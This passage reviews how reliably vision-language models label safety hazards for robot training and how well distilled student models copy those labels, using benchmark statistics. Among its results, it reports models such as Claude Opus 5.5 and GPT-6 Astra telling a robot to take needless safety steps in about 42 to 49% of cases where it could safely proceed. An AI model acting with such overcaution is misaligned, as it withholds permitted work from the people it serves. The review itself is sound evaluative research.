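Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy was 50% because it called every image safe, not because it guessed at random. It detected none of the 250 failures, so its true recall on such images is very probably below 1.2%. A student trained on these labels could match its teacher perfectly by always returning "safe".

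In *SafeCasa*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the same behavior in a different test. They showed six VLMs whole episodes from a simulated kitchen, each as a grid of 16 moments seen from four cameras, and asked whether the robot had dropped or hit anything. Qwen3-VL-8B labeled all 389 episodes safe. Its accuracy on the larger of the two test sets was 67%, because two-thirds of those episodes were safe. The prompt probably wasn't the cause, since other models did much better with it. GPT-4o's published scores imply that it caught 42 of the 83 unsafe episodes in the larger set and wrongly flagged 30 of the 166 safe ones.

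Qwen3-VL-8B no longer gave the same answer for every episode after Kim and colleagues fine-tuned it on 975 labelled episodes, plus copies with different kitchen colours and textures. It found 39 of 64 unsafe episodes in a test set similar to its training data. On episodes produced by a robot policy, it found 42 of 83, the same number as GPT-4o, and raised 22 false alarms to GPT-4o's 30. However, the test frames for each unsafe episode came from around the moment the hazard began. Developers labelling new footage don't know that moment, so recall would probably be lower in practice.

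A VLM can also be biased toward answering "unsafe". RoboBrain2.0-32B flagged 85.6% of the failures in the eleven-VLM test, but also 64.4% of the safe images. Yet it labeled nearly all the ten-frame clips safe, so its bias depended on how the researchers posed the question.

A yes-or-no answer can also discard useful information. If a VLM's internal danger score is 0.05 for safe images and 0.3 for failures, it will label both "safe", even though a threshold of 0.2 would separate them. ShieldVLA uses the same Qwen3-VL-8B as its teacher, but its graded scores avoid this problem as long as they tend to be higher for more dangerous frames.

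### The same score for every question

Tayal and Nambi checked the labels' accuracy on the wheeled robot, where the simulator supplies the true distance to the obstacle. They used about 160 robot positions and focused on the moments before contact. The table gives the AUROC for two teacher sizes, with the original rubric and with the version that adds two questions.

| Teacher | Five questions | Seven questions |
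|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.512 | 0.608 |

The smaller model gave every question the same score on a given frame, which reduced the rubric to the single overall rating it was meant to replace. For example, if every score is 0.3, the weighted total is $19\times0.3=5.7$. The larger model gave separate scores, but with the original five questions it was still barely better than guessing. Its AUROC rose to 0.608 only with the added questions.

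So small a test leaves a lot of uncertainty. For an AUROC of $A$ measured on $n_u$ unsafe and $n_s$ safe frames, a common approximation for the standard error is:

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{A(1-A)+(n_u-1)\Big(\frac{A}{2-A}-A^2\Big)+(n_s-1)\Big(\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-A^2\Big)}{n_u\,n_s}$$

Tayal and Nambi don't report how many of the positions were unsafe. If half were, the standard error for 0.608 is about 0.044, which gives a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.70. If only 20 were unsafe, the interval runs from 0.47 to 0.75, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. The other three results are compatible with guessing in either case.

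The best result is probably also too high. The larger VLM devised the two new questions from mistakes made on the same positions used to test them, so questions that happen to suit those frames score higher. Testing on new positions would give a fairer estimate.

On the household robot, the 8-billion-parameter teacher had an AUROC of 0.548 over 9,344 frames, and the smaller one had 0.539. These figures look just as poor but are much harder to interpret, because each frame's "true" label was copied from its episode. Suppose 10% of the frames in unsafe episodes show a violation, and a perfect VLM flags exactly those frames. It would score the other 90% the same as frames from safe episodes, so its AUROC would be only $0.1\times1+0.9\times0.5=0.55$. An AUROC near 0.55 could therefore come from an excellent teacher or a poor one. The larger model's scores do seem to carry some information, since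 their rank correlation with the episode's total cost was 0.27, versus 0.09 for the smaller model's.

### A score that depends on the captions' setting

VLMs that return a similarity score can fail in a less obvious way. Tetteh and Fleming studied a safety score from CLIP that compares each frame of a racing simulation with eight captions. Four describe safe driving, such as "the racecar is following the track perfectly with smooth steering", and four describe danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". With $x$ for CLIP's numerical encoding of the frame and $t$ for that of a caption, the score is the difference between two average similarities:

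$$m=\frac14\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{safe}}\cos(x,t)\;-\;\frac14\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{danger}}\cos(x,t)$$

The method they audited converts $m$ into a confidence value between 0 and 1, which falls as $m$ approaches zero from above.

They scored recordings of three policies that had never received the score, so the score could not have influenced the driving. The recordings covered 180 episodes with 130 contacts, each preceded by at least 20 contact-free steps. For each contact, they compared the confidence shortly beforehand with its value at a contact-free moment in the same episode. Confidence began to fall about 20 steps before contact. Shortly before contact, it was on average 0.16 lower than at the contact-free moment, or about 0.8 standard deviations.

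The drop in confidence doesn't seem to come from CLIP detecting the approaching obstacle. The drop was still between 0.13 and 0.15 when the researchers compared moments with hazards at similar distances and in similar directions. Confidence also stayed at about the same lower level as the car got closer, when a hazard detector should have reacted more strongly.

The drop was larger when hazards were far away. It was 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was in the farthest third of distances, and 0.34 (with an interval that included zero) when it was in the nearest third. Tetteh and Fleming did not formally test the difference, but a hazard detector would produce the opposite order.

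They then rewrote the four safe captions and scored the same frames again. The table gives the change in average similarity before contact, in standard deviations.

| Captions | Change before contact | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original safe captions | −0.53 | −0.87 to −0.19 |
| Safe captions with "not" added | −0.51 | −0.84 to −0.17 |
| Absurd captions, such as "the racecar is made of cheese" | −0.36 | −0.73 to 0.00 |
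| Unrelated captions, such as "a bowl of fruit on a wooden table" | +0.44 | +0.03 to +0.86 |
| Original danger captions | −0.23 | −0.55 to +0.10 |

Adding "not" to the captions reversed their meaning but barely changed the result. Changing the subject from a racecar to a bowl of fruit reversed the result. Similarity to the danger captions did not rise before contact, although it would have if CLIP had recognised an approaching crash.

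Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the score mainly measures how much a frame resembles the scene that all eight captions share, a racecar on a track. A car often turns off its line before it hits anything, and the driver's view then shows less of the track. Similarity to the safe captions falls further than similarity to the danger captions, so the difference between them shrinks. For example, if average similarity fell from 0.30 to 0.27 for the safe captions and from 0.28 to 0.26 for the danger captions, $m$ would halve even though the frame had become less like the danger captions.

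As a further check, they averaged the similarity to all eight captions without separating safe from danger. In a larger set of nine policies, this average dropped 73% as much as the original score. Simple image statistics also changed before contact. Edge density, which can be calculated without a language model, dropped about two-thirds as much as the score.

A score of this kind can still give useful warnings on the racetrack where the researchers tested it. But a student trained on it might learn to recognise unusual views of the track. It might then assign a low cost to a car heading straight for a barrier in a familiar-looking scene, and a high cost to a harmless detour.

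The conclusion applies most firmly to the smaller of the two CLIP models tested. With the same captions, similarity to the danger group rose clearly before contact in the larger CLIP model, and less consistently in Qwen2-VL-7B, a VLM that answers in text. The researchers did not test the rewritten captions on either of these models, so the rise could reflect real recognition of danger. The evidence that wording matters this much is also weaker for VLMs that answer in text. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) reports similar results across changes to the prompt's wording, the order of the answer options and the output format.

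### The effect of the camera view

Tetteh and Fleming compared four cameras in a driving task. Before contact, confidence fell by 0.45 standard deviations in the driver's view, but by only 0.14 from a camera following the car and by less than 0.1 from overhead. They had predicted that the driver's view would also work best in two other simulated tasks. In the navigation task, however, only the overhead views worked, and in a button-pressing task three of the four views showed a drop. They suspected that the flat hazards in the navigation task were hard to see from the robot's height, but making the hazards taller produced no clear shift toward the robot's own view.

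Wang and colleagues tested stronger VLMs on a robot sharing simulated rooms with a person. The VLM used three moments from a clip to classify the robot as safe, touching the person, or touching furniture or a wall. The table gives the average F1 over these three answers. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100.

| What the labeller receives | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | Human expert |
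|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head | 50.9 | 46.8 | 49.6 | 58.3 |
| Those cameras and two outside views | 56.2 | 51.2 | 46.3 | 74.1 |
| A map of both paths from above | 37.3 | 39.2 | 24.2 | not tested |

The outside views helped two of the VLMs and the human expert, but not Gemini Robotics-ER. The map was the worst input for recognising contact but the best for avoiding false alarms. In a separate task, the VLMs had to warn if a collision would happen within about the next second. In clips where the robot and the person came close without touching, GPT-5.5 raised an alarm 77% of the time with the cameras on the robot and the person, and 34% of the time with the map.

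Contact with furniture and walls was the hardest to recognise. Averaged over models and inputs, the VLMs identified 21% of these collisions, compared with 39% of collisions with the person. In one example, a wall filled the view from the robot's arm, but the VLM labelled the moment safe on the grounds that the robot's body must be further back. The human expert also did badly on these collisions with only the first two cameras, because neither showed the robot's whole body. With the outside views, the expert's F1 on these collisions rose from 34 to 60, while GPT-5.5's rose from 35 to 43. Many of the labels would therefore still be wrong with better cameras, although some would be corrected.

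Labelling happens before policy training, so developers using a simulator can render extra views for the teacher that the robot will never have. Real footage is more limiting. In 50 indoor clips of a real robot among people, GPT-5.5 correctly judged whether the robot was within a metre of someone 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Its distance estimates correlated with the measured distances at only 0.24.

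### Agreement with people

People usually agree about plainly visible hazards. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked three experts whether a robot should, for example, continue, refuse or ask for help in 320 situations. Their agreement was 0.84 for single images and 0.81 for sequences, measured by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

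VLMs agree with people much less when they have to judge the footage for themselves. GPT-4o's results on the policy-generated episodes in SafeCasa, which people had labelled, imply a kappa of about 0.34. The tasks differ, so the gap between 0.34 and 0.84 is a rough guide at best. Cui and colleagues also report kappas between 0.70 and 0.87 for VLMs compared with human graders, but those VLMs were given the correct answers and asked to mark written ones, which is much easier than deciding from an image whether a gripper has touched a bottle.

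Human labels of contact also contain errors. *SafeStage* (2026) compares automatic safety checks with human reviews of 240 robot videos, but treats the reviews only as a consistency check because people can miss brief contacts. Kim and colleagues left out 80 of their 600 policy-generated episodes, some because the contact was very light or hard to judge. Real footage includes such cases, so a VLM may agree with people less often on real footage than in the published test.

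### Newer models

VLM safety labels can become more accurate than they were in the 2026 results. Google's report on *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes its reasoning model as better than the previous version at recognising physical risks and when to intervene. That comparison used ASIMOV-2.0, a human-labelled safety benchmark from *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025).

Cui and colleagues tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model had to choose how a robot should respond to a situation, identify the risk and propose a suitable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 got all three right in 56.1% of 1,092 single-image tasks and 61.5% of 540 sequences. When the robot should have refused, asked for clarification, taken precautions or sought human help, the model told it to proceed in fewer than 5% of cases. The model was more often too cautious, choosing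 another response in 49% of the single-image tasks where the robot could safely have proceeded. GPT-6 Astra did so in 42%.

As cost labels, these answers would contain many false alarms and few missed hazards, the reverse of the eleven-VLM test's results. But the newer models' low miss rate may not carry over to contact detection. The images came from AI-generated videos, and the developers removed frames in which key objects were hidden. The models also had to respond to a visible hazard, such as a blade pointing at someone, rather than detect a slight touch. The contact tests described above did not include Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

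Even within this benchmark, progress between model generations was uneven. The share of fully correct answers rose from 48.5% for GPT-5.5 to 55.8% for GPT-6 Astra on single images, but fell from 60.9% to 57.2% on sequences. GPT-6 Astra had helped to check the reference answers, which might favour it slightly.

Smaller models, which need less compute to use as teachers, were more likely to miss hazards. Qwen3.5-4B had the robot proceed in 65% of the single-image tasks that needed a safety response. After Cui and colleagues trained it on about 40,000 examples, that figure fell to 7%. On sequences, training cut the figure from 23% to zero, but it also raised the rate of unnecessary safety responses from 47% to 72% of the cases where the robot could have continued.

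## Comparing the small model with its teacher

Small students can be very fast and still follow their teachers closely. In the best-documented robot example, the student scores videos about a hundred times as fast as its teacher, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.88. Checking whether the student is right is much harder, because it takes a third set of labels from people or a simulator. Most robot studies don't compare a student with both its teacher and these labels. The closest comparisons are in studies of driving explanations and text moderation.

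### Speed

Wu and colleagues use a teacher model that takes about 2.8 seconds to judge each robot video on one GPU, because it writes out its reasoning before giving the scores. Their student model returns the scores directly.

| | Teacher (8 billion parameters) | Student (98 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| One video | 2.8 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| One training step (16 videos) | 12 to 45 seconds | 0.32 seconds |
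| 1,000 training steps | 12,000 to 45,000 seconds | 320 seconds |
| GPU memory | 16 to 20 GB | 0.5 to 1 GB |

The lower figures for the teacher apply if it scores four videos in parallel. Over 1,000 steps, scoring takes 3 to 12 hours with the teacher and about 5 minutes with the student.

The 320 seconds don't include the time the teacher periodically spends scoring fresh videos to update the student. The teacher would take 2,800 seconds to score 1,000 fresh videos one at a time, nearly nine times as long as all the student's work. The total time saved therefore depends on how often the student needs updating.

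A student model that runs on the robot has to finish computing before the next action is due. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* reports that its filters took 9 to 19 milliseconds to encode an image, predict the next state and choose a safe action. A robot arm that acts 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds per action, so even the slowest filter would finish in time.

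A smaller model isn't always fast enough, though. In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained hazard detectors with 2 and 4 billion parameters that write a description of the hazard. The smaller one takes 0.535 seconds per image. At that speed, scoring 10 million training steps one at a time on a single GPU would take about 62 days.

### Agreement with the teacher

Wu and colleagues tested four student designs by how closely their scores matched the teacher's. They chose ViT, a vision transformer. ResNet-50 is an older type of image network.

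| Student's image network | Correlation with teacher | Mean squared error | Time per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reads only the instruction) | 0.52 | 0.421 | 4 ms |
| ResNet-50 | 0.79 | 0.186 | 13 ms |
| ViT, all layers fixed | 0.84 | 0.142 | 18 ms |
| ViT, last four layers trained | 0.88 | 0.096 | 20 ms |

Training the last four layers reduced the squared error by about a third and added only 2 milliseconds. The errors are hard to interpret in absolute terms. On a scale from 0 to 1, a student that always answered 0.5 would have a squared error of at most 0.25, but the instruction-only student's error is 0.421. The researchers may have added up the errors of all six scores or used a different scale.

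The instruction-only student does not receive the video, but its scores still correlate at 0.52 with the teacher's, so some instructions must tend to get higher scores than others. This part of the agreement does not help train the video generator, which makes several videos for the same instruction and learns from the differences in their scores. If the full student relies on the instruction to the same extent, its correlation with the teacher among videos with the same instruction would be about 0.83. That is still high, but the problem could be worse for a robot cost model. It might learn that kitchens are riskier than corridors and agree well with its teacher overall, without distinguishing safe from unsafe movements in the kitchen.

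The teacher's own scores had a correlation of 0.89 with human scores on 50 videos. Even two high correlations leave the third one uncertain. If $r_{ST}$ is the correlation between student and teacher, $r_{TH}$ between teacher and humans, and $r_{SH}$ between student and humans, all on the same videos, then:

$$\big|\,r_{SH}-r_{ST}\,r_{TH}\,\big|\ \le\ \sqrt{(1-r_{ST}^2)(1-r_{TH}^2)}$$

Given correlations of 0.88 and 0.89, the student's correlation with human scores could be anywhere from 0.57 to almost 1. If the student's departures from the teacher were unrelated to the teacher's departures from human scores, it would be 0.78, slightly better than the 0.75 GPT-4.1 achieved without any special training. At 0.57, the student would be no better than the teacher's base model before fine-tuning (0.58). Having the student score the same 50 videos would measure this correlation directly and would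 take almost no effort.

### Grading the result with the same judge

Wu and colleagues used the student's scores to train their video generator and then used the teacher to grade the generator's videos. The average grade was 8.52 out of 10, compared with 7.74 for iVideoGPT, the best competing model.

This test is partly circular. The student had learned to reproduce the teacher's scores, so training the generator on the student's scores indirectly trained it to score well with the teacher. If the teacher gave high scores to smooth videos in which the gripper never quite closes on the object, the student would reward such videos, the generator would learn to produce them, and the teacher would score them highly. A robot policy would have the same problem if it were trained on a distilled cost and tested with the VLM that the cost was distilled from.

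In one of two outside checks, the researchers compared nine VLM judges, including the teacher, with human scores on the 50 videos. The teacher agreed with people best, and it put 87.6% of video pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 73.8% for GPT-4.1. This supports the teacher's accuracy on ordinary test videos, half of them deliberately damaged recordings and half from other generators. But the other judges did not regrade the competing generators, so the check can't show whether training on the student's scores inflated the 8.52.

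The other check is more informative. People compared pairs of videos without knowing which model had made them.

| Competing model | Grade from teacher | People preferred the trained model | Tie | People preferred the competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iVideoGPT | 7.74 | 66.7% | 10.0% | 23.3% |
| RLVR-World | 6.54 | 59.3% | 14.0% | 26.7% |
| Wan2.2 (fine-tuned) | 6.01 | 62.0% | 12.7% | 25.3% |

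People preferred the trained model to all three competitors, and this result can't be a by-product of the teacher's scoring. The teacher had rated iVideoGPT the best of the three competitors, but it did worst in the human comparison. Wu and colleagues don't give the number of comparisons. The percentages would be consistent with 150 comparisons per competitor, in which case the differences between competitors could be due to chance. The study therefore supports the conclusion that people prefer the trained model, but not the size of its lead or the teacher's ranking of the other three.

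The teacher's grade also rose from 8.09 to 8.52 when the researchers kept updating the student during training. Each update brings the student's scores closer to the teacher's, so one would expect a higher grade from the teacher even if people saw no improvement. The human study did not include the version without updates.

A driving study gives some idea of how much it can matter to use the same judge for training and evaluation. *VeriFine* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained a driving policy that explains its decisions in words, using rewards from a distilled judge. After three rounds, the final version of that judge scored the policy's explanations 15.1 points higher than the untrained policy's on a 100-point scale. A separate judge, which did not supply the reward and compares each explanation with a human-written one, found a gain of 11.1 points.

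About a quarter of the improvement therefore disappears with the separate judge. Some of that difference may be legitimate. Zhou and colleagues point out that a driver often has several sensible options, and a judge that relies on a human-written answer can mark down a good alternative.

### A student, its teacher and human scores

Zhou and colleagues also compared the teacher's and student's scores with human scores on 732 driving scenarios not used to develop the judge. The teacher was Claude Opus 5 with a detailed rubric, and the student was a VLM with about 2 billion parameters.

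| | Correlation with human scores | Mean absolute error (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Student | 0.82 | 0.17 |

The student lost little in correlation, but its average error was about 30% larger. For a cost budget, the second loss matters more.

A student can also score well on average but fail on hard cases. The first-round student had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores on its own test set, but only 0.07 on a later set of challenging scenarios. Experts and an AI agent then revised the rubric together, and the team distilled a new student, which had a correlation of 0.74 on the challenging scenarios. The revision changed both the teacher's labels and the student, so the improvement doesn't show which of them had caused the failure.

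These results would apply to a robot cost model only if a much smaller student could do as well on a different kind of judgment. The driving student has about twenty times as many parameters as Wu and colleagues' student, and its image encoder was already trained on many driving videos. The driving student also grades written explanations, which can contain obvious mistakes such as a missed traffic light. A robot cost, by contrast, is close to zero in most frames and may depend on a few pixels between a gripper and a glass.

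### Safe and unsafe states with the same code

Some of a student's errors come from its encoder and have nothing to do with its labels. If a safe state $x$ and an unsafe state $x'$ have the same code (the latent state that the encoder produces), the student has to give them the same cost $\hat c$. With $c$ for the true cost, the two errors satisfy:

$$|\hat c-c(x)|+|\hat c-c(x')|\ \ge\ |c(x)-c(x')|$$

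If the true costs are 0 and 1, the two errors must add up to at least 1. Even perfect labels from a better teacher can't bring this total below 1.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* measures how often such conflicts arise. In its test, a planner steers a ball through a simulated maze with a randomly placed block. The block appears in the camera image but doesn't affect the readings of the ball's position and speed. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

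In practice, two camera images hardly ever have exactly the same code, so the researchers sorted similar codes and actions into groups, which they call cells. Cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe actions and $b_j$ hazards. The overlap is the share of safe actions that are in a cell with at least one hazard:

$$D_0=\frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge 1}a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Suppose 60 of 100 safe actions are in cells without hazards and the other 40 are in cells that also contain hazards. If a filter makes one decision per cell and blocks every hazard, it must also block those 40 safe actions. The overlap, 40% here, is therefore the minimum share of safe actions that such a filter refuses.

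The researchers compared three encoders. They also trained a classifier on each encoder's codes and set its threshold to let through about 2% of all hazards. Each classifier could make different decisions within a cell.

| Encoder's training | Overlap | Paired scenes told apart | Block hazards let through | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To predict what happens next | 96–97% | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
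| To predict what happens next and the safety labels | 94–96% | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| On safety labels, separately from the world model | 44–46% | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

Each of the 600 pairs of scenes shows the same ball making the same movement, but the block's position makes the action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. With the first encoder, the classifier gave the same answer to both scenes in every pair, refusing both in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. The encoder had in effect discarded the information about the block.

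Adding the safety labels to the world model's training, as VLM-SAFE does, helped very little here. The separate encoder did much better even though its code had only 20 numbers, compared with 192 in the world model's, so a lack of space in the code doesn't explain the poor result. But the comparison covers only one maze and one world model, and the separate encoder also used a different network design. Giving the safety labels more weight in the joint training might have helped.

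All three filters caught about 98% of hazards overall, but the first missed 15.3% of those involving the block. The labels came from the simulator, so a VLM's labelling errors would add to the filters' own errors.

Developers can also start with an encoder that has learned general visual features from a large image collection. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* tested five such encoders in simulation, again with labels from the simulator. For street driving, it reported the correlation between a failure classifier's scores and the true labels. With one version of DINOv2, which was trained on a wide range of photographs, the correlation was 0.24 when the encoder stayed fixed and 0.60 when it was trained further on the task. With VC-1, whose training included images from robotics, further training lowered the correlation from 0.56 to 0.43.

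Adaptation helped more reliably when the researchers trained complete safety filters, reducing violations in 16 of 18 cases. With the same version of DINOv2, average violations per episode fell from 4.96 to 0.60 in a simple car task. In a harder obstacle course, they fell from 48.6 to 30.7, but the rate at which the robot reached its goal also fell, from 44% to 26%.

Choi and colleagues kept their image encoder fixed because training it made their models worse at explaining the hazard, even though it made them better at detecting risk. This drawback would not apply to a student model that returns only a cost, because it doesn't have to explain anything.

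### Copied errors and lost categories

The best evidence on how errors pass from teacher to student comes from text moderation. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained much smaller students on about 97,000 prompts labelled by their teacher, Llama Guard 3, a language model that detects harmful prompts. They tested all the models on 6,361 other prompts, with labels from public benchmarks rather than from the teacher.

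| Model | Parameters | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Recall + specificity − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% | 0.688 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% | 0.670 |
| DistilBERT student | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% | 0.668 |

DistilBERT catches more harmful prompts than its teacher but raises twice as many false alarms. On the measure in the last column, which combines the two rates, both students score about 0.02 below the teacher. With only 600 harmless prompts in the test, that difference could be due to chance. On average, a student with less than a hundredth of the teacher's parameters performed almost as well as the teacher.

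The results by category are less even. The table gives F1 on the main test set for each type of harm.

| Category | Teacher | Qwen2.5 student | DistilBERT student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 0.775 | 0.698 | 0.703 |
| Sexual content | 0.734 | 0.631 | 0.646 |
| Self-harm | 0.684 | 0.542 | 0.671 |
| Hate and defamation | 0.513 | 0.463 | 0.482 |
| Harmful advice | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.309 |
| Private information | 0.389 | 0.416 | 0.366 |
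| Nonviolent crime | 0.384 | 0.354 | 0.323 |

Both students score lowest in the three categories where the teacher does worst. They may have copied its errors, but a smaller version of Llama Guard, which labelled almost none of the training prompts, is weak in the same three categories. The researchers suspect that the categories are poorly defined. A robot student might likewise miss contact with glass because its teacher did, or because glass is hard for any model to see with the robot's camera.

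There is clearer evidence that a student can lose a rare category that its teacher detects. Only about 1,300 of the 97,000 prompts had a self-harm label. To compensate, da Cruz Filho and colleagues weighted each category's positive examples by the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples, up to 12, which gave self-harm a weight of roughly 8.6. They then retrained one of their smallest students, with about 4 million parameters, without the weights.

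| Small student | With weights | Without weights |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for self-harm | 0.573 | 0.196 |
| Harmful prompts caught | 48.7% | 26.0% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 16.7% | 9.0% |

Both versions were trained on the same teacher labels, so the teacher can't account for the difference. Without the weights, the student classified far more prompts as safe. The researchers ran this comparison only once, on a weak network, but the effect is much larger than the others they tested.

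In a robot dataset, rarity and labelling errors would compound each other. If a hazard appeared in 1% of ShieldVLA's 9,344 household frames, it would be in about 93 of them. If the VLM recognised it only 20% of the time, about 19 of those would be labelled correctly. Giving those 19 extra weight could help the student learn from them, but the student would still learn from the other 74 that the hazard is safe.

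Da Cruz Filho and colleagues also tested the effect of correcting known mistakes by the teacher, Llama Guard. It had often failed to flag artificial examples of personal data, and it had passed some prompts from collections that contain only harmful ones. They corrected or removed up to about 1,950 labels (2.6% of the training set). The small student then caught 48.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 47.8% without the corrections, a difference too small to be meaningful.

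The student may still have copied the mistakes. The test covered all kinds of harmful prompts, while the corrections applied to a few specific sources. Similarly, a robot's student model could copy its teacher's failure to detect glass with little effect on its overall accuracy if glass is rare in the test.

Error totals don't show whether the student copied the teacher's mistakes, either. The teacher missed 1,520 of the 5,761 harmful prompts, and the Qwen2.5 student missed 1,683. The student may have missed all the prompts that the teacher missed and 163 others, or a completely different set. Telling these possibilities apart would require comparing the models' errors prompt by prompt.

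### Measuring a robot cost model against both

We know of no study that compares a distilled robot safety model with both its VLM teacher and ground truth. Choi and colleagues came close when they tested their hazard detectors on 329 real photographs. They paired each photograph with a proposed action and labelled by hand whether the action was risky.

| Model | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on synthetic images |
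|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55.8% | 69.1% |
| 4-billion-parameter detector | 54.3% | 71.2% |
| Same model before training | 47.3% | 58.3% |
| 2-billion-parameter detector | 51.6% | 68.3% |
| Same model before training | 47.2% | 59.4% |

The trained detectors are about as accurate as GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.1 was not their teacher. Their training labels came from the design of each scenario. For example, the researchers specified a plant above a power strip and marked "water the plant" as risky. GPT-5.1 helped write the scenarios and check the images, so it influenced the training data. Still, the similar accuracies don't show how well a student model reproduces a VLM's judgments.

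All the models did poorly on the real photographs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 58.4%, while people answered 85.6% of a sample correctly. Accuracy does not distinguish missed hazards from false alarms, and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised many false alarms, flagging 83.3% of the harmless cases.

A direct test of a distilled cost model would need episodes that the student was not trained on, with the true label and hazard type for every violation. The teacher and student would score the same frames. Each violation would then fall into one of four groups, as in this invented example with 100 violations of each hazard type.

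| Hazard | Both catch it | Only teacher | Only student | Neither | Teacher's recall | Student's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a table | 70 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 80% | 75% |
| Hitting a glass | 15 | 5 | 2 | 78 | 20% | 17% |

Let $q$ be the share of the teacher's detections that the student loses and $k$ the share of the teacher's misses that the student repeats. The student's recall $R_S$ then follows from the teacher's recall $R_T$:

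$$R_S=(1-q)\,R_T+(1-k)(1-R_T)$$

For the glass, the student loses 5 of the teacher's 20 detections, so $q$ is 25%. It repeats 78 of the teacher's 80 misses, so $k$ is 97.5%. For the table, $q$ is 12.5% and $k$ is 75%. The student's recall is within a few points of the teacher's for both hazards, but the student is much more likely to repeat the teacher's misses with the glass than with the table. The same count for safe frames would show whether it also copies the teacher's false alarms.

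Recall depends on where the developers set the student's threshold, as DistilBERT's extra false alarms show. For a fair comparison, they would need to choose the threshold on separate episodes so that the student and teacher flag safe frames equally often. They would also need to check the student's average cost against the true average.

The student may miss the same violations as the VLM because it copied the VLM's mistakes, or because those violations are hard for any model to detect. Training a second student with the same network and frames, but with true labels, would separate the two explanations. If the second student also missed most of the glass contacts, the cause would be the camera, the network or a shortage of examples. If it caught 70 of the 100, the cause would be the VLM's labels.

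A simulator could supply the true labels for collisions. The test of eleven VLMs already has such labels, so developers would mainly have to train a student on other episodes and run it on the test images. Hazards such as a cup of water over a laptop would need human labels.

When comparing recall, the number of violations matters more than the number of frames. In the table example, the student's recall is 5 points below the teacher's, but with only 100 violations the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 12.5 points below to 2.5 points above. With 1,000 violations and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 2.6 and 7.4 points below, provided the violations came from separate incidents.

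## What policy training experiments show

In most research on VLM safety signals, researchers train a robot policy with the signal and measure how safely the robot behaves. They don't test the labels or the student directly. Policies trained with ShieldVLA, VLM-SAFE and the CLIP-based VLM-Safe-RL had lower costs or fewer serious accidents than some comparable policies in at least some tasks. However, ShieldVLA did almost as well with a teacher whose scores were close to random just before contact, and VLM-Safe-RL's drop in accidents persisted when a constant replaced part of its signal. A safer policy is therefore weak evidence that the cost model recognizes danger.

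Of the three, only VLM-SAFE trains a student to reproduce a VLM's scores.

### ShieldVLA against SafeVLA

Tayal and Nambi tested each policy for 200 episodes on each of their five simulated tasks. An episode counts as a success only if the robot reaches the goal without a violation. The cost is each episode's total, averaged across episodes.

| Task | Success: no constraint | Success: SafeVLA | Success: ShieldVLA | Cost: no constraint | Cost: SafeVLA | Cost: ShieldVLA |
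|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL (simple car) | 8% | 22% | 32% | 45.7 | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| TurtleBot-Nav (wheeled robot) | 30% | 34% | 54% | 22.2 | 14.6 | 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES Nav (household) | 45% | 59% | 68% | 13.2 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES Fetch (household) | 15% | 34% | 49% | 14.1 | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Franka-Reach (robot arm) | 10% | 34% | 45% | 45.0 | 13.4 | 3.50 |

ShieldVLA had a higher success rate and a lower cost than SafeVLA in all five tasks. The average gain in success was 13 percentage points. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57%, but their results table gives about 47%. The text gives ShieldVLA's cost on Dubins-VL as zero, which would make the average reduction 57%, but the table lists it as 1.30.

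The simulator measured these costs, rather than the policy's own teacher, so the test isn't circular. It is less clear how much of the gap is due to chance, because the paper gives a spread over three training seeds for ShieldVLA but only a single figure for SafeVLA. In household navigation, the costs differ by 0.38, while ShieldVLA's standard deviation between seeds is 0.23. In the other four tasks, the difference is at least three times the standard deviation.

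VisionCBF, an earlier method that learns a barrier around unsafe states, had the lowest cost in household navigation (1.22) but succeeded in only 24% of episodes, so low cost alone is not a good result.

### VLM labels against the true margin

For Dubins-VL, Tayal and Nambi also trained a policy using the simulator's exact distance to the nearest obstacle instead of the VLM's margin. It succeeded in 38% of episodes with a cost of 1.13, while ShieldVLA, which was trained on VLM labels, succeeded in 32% with a cost of 1.30. ShieldVLA's standard deviations between seeds were 5 percentage points for success and 0.43 for cost, so the VLM's errors seem to have done little harm on this task.

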